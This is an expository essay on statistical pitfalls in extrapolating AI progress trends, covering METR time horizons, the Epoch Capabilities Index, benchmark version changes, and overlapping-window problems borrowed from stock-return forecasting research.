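# Statistical pitfalls in long-range forecasts of AI progress from compute, loss and investment trends

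## What AI trend forecasts claim, and why research on stock returns bears on them

An AI trend forecast is a prediction about artificial intelligence that assumes a past rate of growth will continue. Forecasters have made such predictions about the computing used for the largest AI systems, the money companies spend on it, the systems' test scores, and the year when machines could do most human work. The growth is usually exponential, meaning the quantity multiplies by about the same factor every year. Many of these forecasts look ten or more years ahead, often using records that cover a shorter period.

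Governments and companies plan around AI trend forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that models built on trends in computing power and hardware investment now place their central estimates for artificial general intelligence in the 2030s. They define this as systems that perform most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They also judge the methods immature, partly because the field lacks forecasts that have come due and can be scored.

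Economists who tried to forecast stock returns years ahead faced similar problems from the 1980s on. They had few separate long periods to learn from, their predictors changed slowly, and relationships that fitted past data closely often failed later. Their experience applies only partly to AI, because technology and share prices grow for different reasons.

### From past values to a future date

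A forecaster starts with a leading indicator, a quantity that can be measured now and used to predict a later outcome. The forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the indicator's past values over calendar time, then extends the line to find the date when it reaches a chosen level. The time from today to that date is the forecast horizon. Sometimes the indicator and the outcome are the same quantity, as when forecasters use past test scores to predict later ones.

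Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into repeated addition. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 has base-2 logarithms 0, 1, 2, 3, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line:

$$\log_2 y_t = a + b\,t + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the indicator in year $t$, $a$ is the starting level of the line, $b$ is its slope in doublings per year, and $e_t$ is the gap between the line and the data in that year. The doubling time is $1/b$ years.

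Take an invented indicator with the values 1, 4, 8, 64 and 128 in five successive years. The logarithms are 0, 2, 3, 6 and 7. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared misses. Its slope comes out at 1.8 doublings a year, a doubling time of 6.7 months. Three further numbers describe the fit:

- R² is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. The squared misses add up to 0.8, against 33.2 for a flat line through the average, so R² is 1 − 0.8/33.2, or 0.98.
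- The standard error of the slope is its typical variation if chance dealt out the misses afresh. Here it is 0.16 doublings a year.
- The t-statistic is the slope divided by its standard error, here about 11. In large samples analysts treat a value above 2 or so as good evidence that the true slope is not zero. With only five points the bar is 3.2.

By all three measures this is an excellent fit. If the line is extended by ten years, the indicator doubles 18 more times and grows about 260,000-fold. If the true slope is one standard error lower, it doubles only 16.4 times and ends up about a third as large. The standard error covers only chance deviations from the line, and its formula assumes that these deviations are independent of one another and that the line stays straight.

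### What forecasters measure

The oldest of the common indicators is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI found that it doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a figure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) cite in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Investment comes earlier, since companies pay for chips and data centres before they can train models on them. One sign of its pace is the computing capacity that the industry adds each quarter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that these quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That figure covers all new AI capacity, much of which serves customers, so it is not a proxy for the training compute of any one model.

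Loss is a language model's average prediction error on text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the fragments that actually came next. Training reduces the loss, and researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate loss to training compute. In the simplest kind, loss is inversely proportional to a small power of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

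Sarma and colleagues give three reasons to take these inputs seriously: compute trends follow from the economics of hardware, investors put their own money behind their expectations, and scaling laws have held with some regularity. But most people want to know what a model will be able to do in 2036 rather than what its loss will be, so forecasts also need a measure of capability.

Ordinary benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with a score, make poor material for long trends. Early models score near zero on a hard benchmark and later ones near 100%, so each test shows progress for only a few years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, gets round this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it:

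$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that passes through one half where capability equals difficulty. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that together best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both.

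The fit uses no dates, yet the capabilities of the leading models rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. Forecasters therefore extend the score itself rather than its logarithm. Ho and colleagues extended it by three years and got about 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5, the best model in their data. They add that this naive forecast leaves out whatever drives the trend. The published ECI uses a different numerical scale for the same kind of estimate. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, measured a rise of 14 ECI points a year at the frontier after that date. The highest score as of November 2026 was 174, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

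### METR's two steps

The other capability measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes successfully half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long an AI can run unattended, and that the AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

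Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the measure, paid skilled professionals to do software and research tasks against the clock, and ran 13 AI models on the same tasks, about eight times each. There were 170 tasks, which took people anything from a second or two to many hours. The first step of the analysis deals with each model separately and fits a success curve:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

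Here $t$ is the time that people need for the task, $\beta$ is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, the curve passed through 50% at 59 minutes and 80% at about 15 minutes. Those two points determine $\beta$, and the resulting curve predicts a success rate of about one third on two-hour tasks.

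The second step plots each model as a point, with its release date on one axis and the logarithm of its 50% time horizon on the other, and fits a line by ordinary least squares. The slope gave a doubling time of 212 days. Release dates are used only in this step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which re-analyzes METR's later data, because it means that the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption built into the success curves.

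Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap to put a range around the 212-day estimate. They randomly resampled the task families, tasks and individual runs 10,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 171 to 249 days. This range accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but the resampling kept the same models and years, so we can learn little from it about what happens if growth speeds up or slows down.

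Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon of 59 minutes to one working month, or 167 hours, takes about 7.4 doublings. At 212 days per doubling, that is about four years and four months from the model's release in February 2025, or the middle of 2029. A doubling time of 171 days gives August 2028, and 249 days gives March 2030. The paper's own range for a one-month horizon is later, from late 2028 to early 2031. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lies above the long-run trend line, so extrapolating from the model gives an earlier date than extrapolating from the line.

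### The precedent in stock returns

A stock's return over some period is the change in its price plus the dividends it paid, as a percentage of the starting price. For much of the twentieth century, most financial economists held that returns were close to unpredictable. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French challenged this in *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns* (1988). The dividend yield is a year's dividends divided by the share price. Fama and French regressed returns over periods from one month to four years on the yield at the start of each period. The yield typically explained less than 5% of the variation in monthly or quarterly returns, but often more than 25% of the variation in returns over two to four years.

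In the same year, John Campbell and Robert Shiller found a similar pattern over periods of up to ten years, using American data going back to 1871. Both the dividend yield and the ratio of past earnings to price seemed to predict stock returns over the next decade much better than over the next year.

A plausible explanation is that yields change slowly, so a year of high expected returns tends to be followed by another. Over several years, the small predictable parts of returns add up, while some of the shocks to prices cancel out. If so, stock returns over several years are easier to forecast than next month's.

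Later researchers found that at least part of the result was a statistical artifact. The dividend yield is persistent, meaning it changes little from one period to the next, and the long returns in these regressions overlapped. Four-year returns starting in 1960 and 1961 have three years in common, so a plot with hundreds of points may contain only about a dozen separate episodes. In simulated markets where a persistent predictor has no power to forecast returns, the slopes and R² values still tend to rise with the length of the return. The usual standard errors did not account for much of this, which made t-statistics too large, and many predictors that had looked promising did poorly on data from later years. Economists still disagree about how much predictability remains.

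### How far the comparison goes

AI forecasters have a shorter record to work with than Campbell and Shiller did. METR's series begins with GPT-2 in 2019, and the public chart ends with a model added in May 2026. That is about seven years, which is shorter than the period a ten-year forecast covers. The ECI covers no more time than that. Compute and investment also behave like persistent predictors, since each year's figure is close to the previous year's plus the usual growth, and many other things rose over the same years.

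In other ways, AI trends are easier to study than stock returns, which are mostly noise. American shares have returned very roughly 10% a year over the past century, but single years commonly land 15 or 20 percentage points above or below that, so any predictable part is hard to see. METR's measure, by contrast, doubled about ten times between 2019 and 2025, a more than thousandfold rise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could move the models' 50% time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would swamp most findings about stock returns, but it is small compared with a thousandfold rise, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

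Traders also remove predictable returns by trading on them. If a high dividend yield reliably signalled good returns, investors would buy at once, raising the price and shrinking the later return. Technology has no equivalent effect. Forecasting faster chips does not make chips slower, and a confident forecast may even attract investment that helps it come true. Nguyen and Fithian presume that METR's chart has already persuaded many people of AI's future investment returns.

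The doubt about whether the dividend yield was ever related to stock returns at all has little force for AI trends. AI capability has grown fast for years, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, reports that it still is. A large t-statistic on a trend line adds almost nothing to this, because it is evidence against zero growth, which hardly anyone believes in. A ten-year forecast depends on the much stronger assumption that the growth rate stays about the same throughout. At a doubling time of seven months, METR's measure grows by a factor of roughly 145,000 in ten years. At twelve months the factor is about 1,000, and at five months it is nearly 17 million.

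Some growth rates could not have lasted. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months for ten years after 2018, it would have grown about 40 billion-fold. Even if computing had become a hundred times cheaper, a training run that cost $1 million at the start would have cost about $400 trillion at the end, several times the world's annual economic output.

Growth rates can also rise, as they already have in AI. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024. A forecaster who had extended the earlier ECI trend in March 2024 would have predicted little more than half of the growth that followed.

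## Defining the forecast and checking what its data measure

A forecast can be marked right or wrong later only if it states in advance a target, an indicator, a data period, a forecast horizon and a threshold. Nobody could score "AI will handle year-long projects by the mid-2030s", because in 2036 people could still argue about which AI systems count, what sort of project the forecaster meant, and how often the AI has to succeed.

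Suppose an analyst in December 2026 uses METR's record to predict the frontier 50% time horizon, meaning that of the best model available, ten years later. Call this the 2036 forecast. Written out, it might look like this:

| Part | The 2036 forecast |
|---|---|
| Target | The longest 50% time horizon of any publicly released model in December 2036, on self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks |
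| Indicator | The same measure for earlier models that led the field when they came out |
| Data period | 2019 (GPT-2) to February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Forecast horizon | Ten years from December 2026 |
| Threshold | 2,000 hours, about one working year |

The analyst extends the line from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that led METR's ranking in March 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Because the line starts from Opus 4.6, it has to cover ten years and ten months for a ten-year forecast.

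At METR's original doubling time of 212 days, the time horizon would double 18.7 times by December 2036, reaching 5 million hours, or about 2,500 working years. Jonas Moss's re-analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), estimates a doubling time of about four months in METR's newer data, which would give a time horizon of 36 million working years.

It is hard to know what either number would mean, which is a good reason to include a threshold. The 212-day line passes 2,000 hours in about May 2030. A forecast that the time horizon will still be below 2,000 hours at the end of 2036 makes a testable claim that the average doubling time from February 2026 on will be longer than 17.6 months.

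The forecast also needs a rule for scoring it. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that take a person at most 30 hours. That is six doublings short of the threshold, so whoever scores the forecast in 2036 will need different tasks. The analyst should say now how to convert results from the new tasks to the old scale, and whether the forecast lapses if nobody can convert them.

### How much data there is

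Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but concluded that the records could not support the analysis, so *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* audits them instead. Costa froze the evidence on 12 August 2026, with 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections.

Of the 62 systems, 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model, and 27 are closed. Costa found training compute estimates for all the open-weight systems but for only eight of the closed ones. METR results exist for 26 systems, all of them closed, and only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a METR result.

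A forecaster who wants to predict time horizons from training compute therefore has seven data points in this record. None is open-weight, and none dates from 2026, because every closed system from that year lacks a compute estimate. The gaps depend on what companies choose to publish, so the seven may not be typical of the rest. The 2036 forecast avoids this problem by using only release dates, but it contains no explanation of why the line rises or what might stop it.

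Costa also counted events by source. Excluding releases and the like, the record has 71 quantitative events, and 52 of them (73.2%) come from METR's programme. The sum of the sources' squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, is 0.542. Its inverse is 1.85, so the record is about as concentrated as if it came from two equally large sources. Counting 52 METR events also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because they appear to be two results for each of the 26 systems, at 50% and 80% success, and METR reads both off the same fitted curve.

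These percentages describe a set of systems that one person, Costa, chose partly because the planned analysis needed them. Costa lists four known systems that are missing and calls the result an audit sample rather than a census. Other data are plentiful, such as the benchmark scores behind the ECI. But for time horizons, forecasters depend very heavily on METR, and an error in METR's tasks or procedure would affect the whole series.

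### When a new version changes the growth rate

METR has changed its tasks more than once. According to a METR progress report (2026), the tasks that drove the result in the original version, Time Horizon 1.0, mostly took people eight hours or less. Measuring stronger models therefore required longer tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that 155 tasks appear in both versions.

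Costa took seven systems with results on both versions and fitted a line between the two sets of logarithms:

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the new version multiplies every time horizon by the same factor and leaves growth rates unchanged. Costa's estimate is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, two models whose time horizons differ by a factor of 64 (six doublings) on the old version would differ by a factor of about 150 (7.2 doublings) on the new one.

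This carries straight over to the trend. Suppose the old time horizons follow $\log_2 h_{\text{old}} = a + b\,t$. Substituting gives

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = (\alpha + \beta a) + \beta b\,t$$

so the growth rate is now $\beta b$. A doubling time of 212 days becomes 176 days, though no model has changed. Over ten years the difference amounts to 3.6 extra doublings, or a result about 12 times as high. An analyst who takes early models from the old version and later ones from the new, without linking them, runs a further risk: any jump between the versions will look like a burst of progress.

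Seven systems are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. When Costa left out one system at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculated that a study this small has an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 0.25, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 31 systems. The fit also ignores error in the old time horizons.

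The answer can also depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa used six systems to relate scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When the scores were converted to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure), the slope was 0.976, close to the slope of 1 that would mean every system's score shifted by the same amount. The slope was 1.312 with raw percentages and 1.984 with logarithms of the percentages.

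The 2036 forecast will have to remain usable through several such changes. In the latest, in November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the title of their update, Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Testing a few dozen models of widely varying strength on both old and new tasks would best protect the forecast, but this has to happen while models still score differently on the old tasks.

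### How precise a single time horizon is

The starting point of the 2036 forecast is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower bound, a gap of about two years of progress at 212 days per doubling.

The interval is wide because METR had few tasks hard enough to test the model. Only 19 software tasks had estimated lengths above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures on long tasks, the data only loosely constrain the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%, especially the upper bound.

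Statisticians can also analyse the same test runs in different ways. Alexander Barry tried many of them in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note for METR. The effects on Claude Opus 4.6 were large:

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
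| Correct for random error in the human times | 7 h 38 min |

In the second row, the model's time horizon falls even though its record improves. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there count heavily against a steep curve. The best fit is then a flatter curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures allows a steeper fit that reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

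The third row depends on a handful of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on some public machine-learning research problems, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks. Barry suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

The last row concerns errors in the human task lengths. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Where METR has no usable timing, it relies on expert estimates, 80% of which fall within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths come from such estimates. METR is likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks it lists as longest, because overestimation helps put a task at the top of the list. To correct for this, Barry adds noise to the lengths, measures how the time horizon changes, and extrapolates back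 to zero noise. Barry regards the result as very uncertain.

METR acknowledges all of this. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), another METR note, Thomas Kwa wrote, "we mean those error bars". The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

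### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

A trend can be much more certain than the points on it. To see why, split the error in a measured time horizon $\hat h_t$ into a constant part $c$ and a part that grows by $d$ each year, both counted in doublings:

$$\log_2 \hat h_t = \log_2 h_t + c + d\,t$$

The constant $c$ moves the line up or down without changing its slope. If METR's human times were all twice too long, every time horizon would be twice too long. The line would reach 2,000 hours one doubling, or about seven months, too early, but the doubling time would still be correct. The term $d$ adds to the slope, so extrapolating ten years multiplies the forecast by $2^{10d}$.

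Differences between kinds of work behave mostly like $c$. Kwa reports that time horizons on visual computer tasks, such as operating a program through its screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than on METR's software tasks, but METR found similar exponential trends across the domains it examined. If the growth rates are the same, a gap of that size corresponds to a delay of three to four years.

ErnestScribbler tested the effect of errors in human times more directly in November 2026. METR averages the times of people who complete a task and treats the average as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those averages widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Including people who tried a task and failed raised the time horizons by 28–47%, because a failed attempt suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times imply. The doubling time stayed within 10% of its original value under these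 changes.

This is reassuring for a forecast of the early 2030s, but less so for one of 2036. Over ten years, a doubling time 10% shorter than 212 days gives 19.1 doublings, and one 10% longer gives 15.7. The shorter doubling time therefore leads to a final value about 11 times as high.

Kwa similarly argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's time horizon, at the start of the series, was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope is much the same. That is a fair defence of a forecast to 2030, but the two values are 2.6 doublings apart. On a straight line from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the choice between them would change a ten-year extrapolation by a factor of 13. Fitting the line through all the models reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

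The errors to look for are those that affect early and late models differently. METR found one in its own code. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure penalized steep success curves, which tended to lower the estimated time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Random error in task lengths may have a similar effect. Barry found that it made little difference to estimates for models before Claude Opus 4.5, but the correction for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 0.65 doublings. If an error that size built up evenly over the seven-year record, it would make ten years of extrapolated growth 1.9 times too large. If it built up over two years, and the analyst fitted only those two years, the growth would be more than nine times too large. Forecasts that use only recent data to capture a recent acceleration are therefore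 much more sensitive to errors in the lengths of the longest tasks. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that most of those tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

ErnestScribbler identifies a possible bias that cannot be ruled out with the public data. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than the people given the easy tasks would have. This would make long tasks look shorter than they should and understate growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

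Similar trends on other benchmarks would be good evidence against all these errors if the benchmarks' faults were independent. A critic of METR's chart, replying to this argument on the news site Transformer, says they are not. Many of the other time horizons also rest on guessed task lengths, and AI companies train hard for all of these tests. An error that grows as companies train harder would bias the slope of every trend in the same direction.

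### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal gains

We have so far assumed that the time a task takes humans is a sensible measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested one part of that assumption, METR's premise that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and used the same curve for all 26 AI models in their data.

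The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks were not much harder for AI than two-minute ones. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The spline models also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. They substantially changed the estimates for six AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

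If ability grew steadily, a model's time horizon would rise quickly through the flat stretch and then more slowly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but they warn that nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks in their data, which take about 30 hours. The threshold in the 2036 forecast is six doublings beyond that.

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics they cite, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, a point on an exam does not represent a fixed amount of ability. Someone who scores six out of ten is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores four. In the ECI, the spacing between models depends on the assumed logistic curve, and other curves could fit the scores as well.

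Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If capability were proportional to those minutes, the step between these two successive versions would exceed all previous progress in AI. The share of METR's tasks that each model solves rises by only about six percentage points with each doubling of the time horizon, so plotting that share gives a fairly straight line where the time horizons show an exponential. Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs grows very rapidly as tasks get harder.

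Time horizons can be defended even if much of this criticism is right. An hour of skilled work has a meaning outside the test, unlike a point on the ECI, and the 2036 forecast is about hours. A model can reach 2,000 hours whether or not that makes it "twice as capable" as a model at 1,000, and it does so on the same day whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or test scores. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's estimates almost exactly match an ability score from their own model ($R^2$ = 0.996), so the chart follows something consistent in the AI models' results, even if "time" is not quite the right name for it.

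That answer works for measuring the past but is weaker for extrapolation, because the analyst has to choose a scale on which to assume progress will follow a straight line. A straight line in hours and a straight line in the logarithm of hours can pass near the same recent points and still give very different forecasts for 2036. METR has evidence for using the logarithm, since an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours did, but Moss finds that several curves fit the newer data about equally well. If units of capability are partly a matter of convention, there is less reason to expect the growth rate on any one scale to stay constant for another decade.

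Very long tasks raise a last difficulty. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. It wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes the next fault. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that many year-long tasks are like this. Most software projects of that length look more like bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each, and AI agents that could reliably do two weeks' work might be able to complete the whole bundle together. Cunningham has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need.

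Kwa asks whether a three-year time horizon would mean completing a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager or completing it alone. METR's task suite could not be used to settle this when Kwa wrote, because none of its tasks involved interaction with a person. The analyst therefore has to choose a definition when writing the 2036 forecast. A reasonable choice is to count only projects that are done without feedback and that one person could not easily divide among others, and to treat the forecast as void if evaluators cannot assemble enough such projects for the test.

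## Counting independent windows and correcting the error bars

The most direct evidence for a ten-year forecast would come from comparing the indicator at the start of earlier ten-year periods with the progress that followed. Even a short record can seem to contain many such periods, because a new one can begin every month. Robert Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance* (2015) has an example from the stock market. Shiller had earlier plotted 106 ten-year returns against share valuations at the start of each period, and by 2015 he could add 17 more, one for each starting year from 1987 to 2003. But ten-year returns that start a year apart are about 90% correlated, even if each year's return is unrelated to the last. The 17 new points cover 26 years, which is only enough for two non-overlapping ten-year returns.

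### How many windows a record is worth

The effective sample size is the number of separate windows that would give as precise a slope as the overlapping ones do. Suppose an analyst has $T$ months of data and uses a predictor $x_t$, such as a valuation ratio or the level of investment, to predict the total change in an outcome over the next $J$ months. The correlation between values of the predictor $j$ months apart is $\rho^j$, and for a persistent predictor $\rho$ is close to 1. Suppose also that the predictor is useless and that monthly changes in the outcome are independent, with variance $\sigma_r^2$.

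The estimated slope is then pure noise. The change over one window has variance $J\sigma_r^2$. Two windows that start $j$ months apart share $J-j$ months, so their covariance is $(J-j)\sigma_r^2$, and it adds to the variance of the slope in proportion to $\rho^j$, the correlation between the predictor's two starting values. Adding up all the pairs gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_J) \approx \frac{\sigma_r^2}{T\sigma_x^2}\left[J + 2\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}(J-j)\rho^j\right]$$

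where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the predictor. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, derive this expression. With $N$ separate windows the variance would be $J\sigma_r^2/(N\sigma_x^2)$. Setting the two equal and solving for $N$ gives the effective sample size:

$$N = \frac{T/J}{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{2}{J^2}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{J-1}(J-j)\rho^j}$$

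If $\rho$ is 0, the sum disappears and $N = T$, so every starting month counts as a new observation. If $\rho$ is 1, the denominator equals 1 and $N = T/J$, the number of separate windows. Next month's point then has the same predictor value as this month's and almost the same outcome, so it adds almost no information.

The predictors in long-range stock forecasts are close to the second case. The monthly ratio of long-run average earnings to share prices has a $\rho$ of about 0.991, so a deviation from its average takes more than six years to shrink by half. With 50 years of data (600 months) and five-year windows, the sum is 1,484 and the denominator is 0.841, so $N$ is 10/0.841, or 11.9. Using hundreds of overlapping windows instead of 10 separate ones therefore raises the effective number of observations only from 10 to about 12. For ten-year windows, the number rises from 5 to 7.

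AI records are much shorter. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, a period of about 200 months. METR's chart covers 86 months of model releases. The table uses $\rho = 0.991$ for both records.

| Record | Window length | Separate windows | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 200 months | 5 years | 3.3 | 4.0 |
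| Training compute, 200 months | 10 years | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| METR time horizons, 86 months | 1 year | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| METR time horizons, 86 months | 2 years | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| METR time horizons, 86 months | 5 years | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| METR time horizons, 86 months | 10 years | 0 | none |

Even these figures are too high. The formula is an approximation for large samples, and it treats all 200 months as possible starting dates, but only 81 complete ten-year windows fit into 200 months, and all of them overlap one another. Using 81 instead of 200 lowers the effective sample size from 2.3 to 0.9. For METR's 86 months, the formula gives 1.0 ten-year windows, although the record is too short to contain even one. The derivation also requires a predictor that varies around a fixed average, but training compute keeps rising. The decimals therefore mean little, but the compute record covers one or two decades'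 worth of experience, and METR's covers less than one.

### Compounding short-run growth

METR's record therefore contains no ten-year period to compare with the 2036 forecast. The forecast takes the annual growth rate, for which the record has about seven separate observations, and compounds it over ten years.

For stock returns, Boudoukh and colleagues say that if the predictor follows a simple, persistent process, it is better to estimate the one-period relationship and the predictor's persistence directly than to run regressions on long windows. The analyst can then calculate the ten-year result from those estimates, which are much more precise than estimates from two or three decades, each treated as a single observation.

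Using one-year windows makes a ten-year forecast depend more heavily on the assumed process. Any error in the annual growth rate compounds over the ten years, and the windows can't reveal a constraint that takes longer than the record to appear. If growth in AI slows after a decade of rapid investment, nobody could learn that from seven years of data, however carefully METR had measured each model.

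### Why the usual corrections fail

Economists have known since at least 1980 that overlapping windows make ordinary standard errors too small. An unusually good month raises the outcome in every window that includes it, so neighboring windows tend to miss the fitted line in the same direction. Ordinary least squares standard errors are calculated as if these misses were independent.

The usual remedy is to measure how strongly the misses are related and enlarge the standard error accordingly. Let $\hat\Gamma_j$ be the estimated covariance between terms $j$ months apart, where each term is the predictor multiplied by the miss. The corrected standard error depends on

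$$\hat S = \hat\Gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{L} w_j\,\hat\Gamma_j$$

Lars Hansen and Robert Hodrick's 1980 version gives full weight to every covariance within the overlap ($w_j = 1$). Whitney Newey and Kenneth West's 1987 version uses weights that decline linearly with distance, $w_j = 1 - j/(L+1)$, so the estimated variance is never negative. The Newey-West correction is a standard option in statistical software and works well when the series is very long compared with the window.

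Long-range forecasts don't meet that condition. The declining weights shrink real covariances. With five-year windows and a predictor that hardly moves, this alone makes the estimated variance a third too small and the standard error 18% too small. Even before weighting, the covariance estimates are too low, because the misses around a fitted line must add up to zero. A long run of positive misses therefore forces negative ones elsewhere, and in a short record this hides much of the true correlation. The method also has to estimate dozens of covariances from a handful of separate windows, so the result is very noisy. The Hansen-Hodrick version sometimes produces a negative variance, from which no standard error can be computed.

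In simulations with 600 months of data, $\rho = 0.991$ and no true relationship, Newey-West standard errors average 0.718 of the correct value for one-year windows and 0.553 for five-year windows, which makes the five-year t-statistics about 81% too large. A test that should wrongly reject the hypothesis of no relationship 2.5% of the time does so 12.1% of the time. The error grows with the length of the window, so a useless predictor will tend to look most convincing in the longest forecasts.

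Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011), in *Improved Inference in Regression with Overlapping Observations*, tested both corrections on samples closer in length to the AI record. They simulated 100 observations with 12-period windows and a less persistent predictor. With either correction, 99% confidence intervals contained the true slope only 87 or 88% of the time, compared with 71% without correction.

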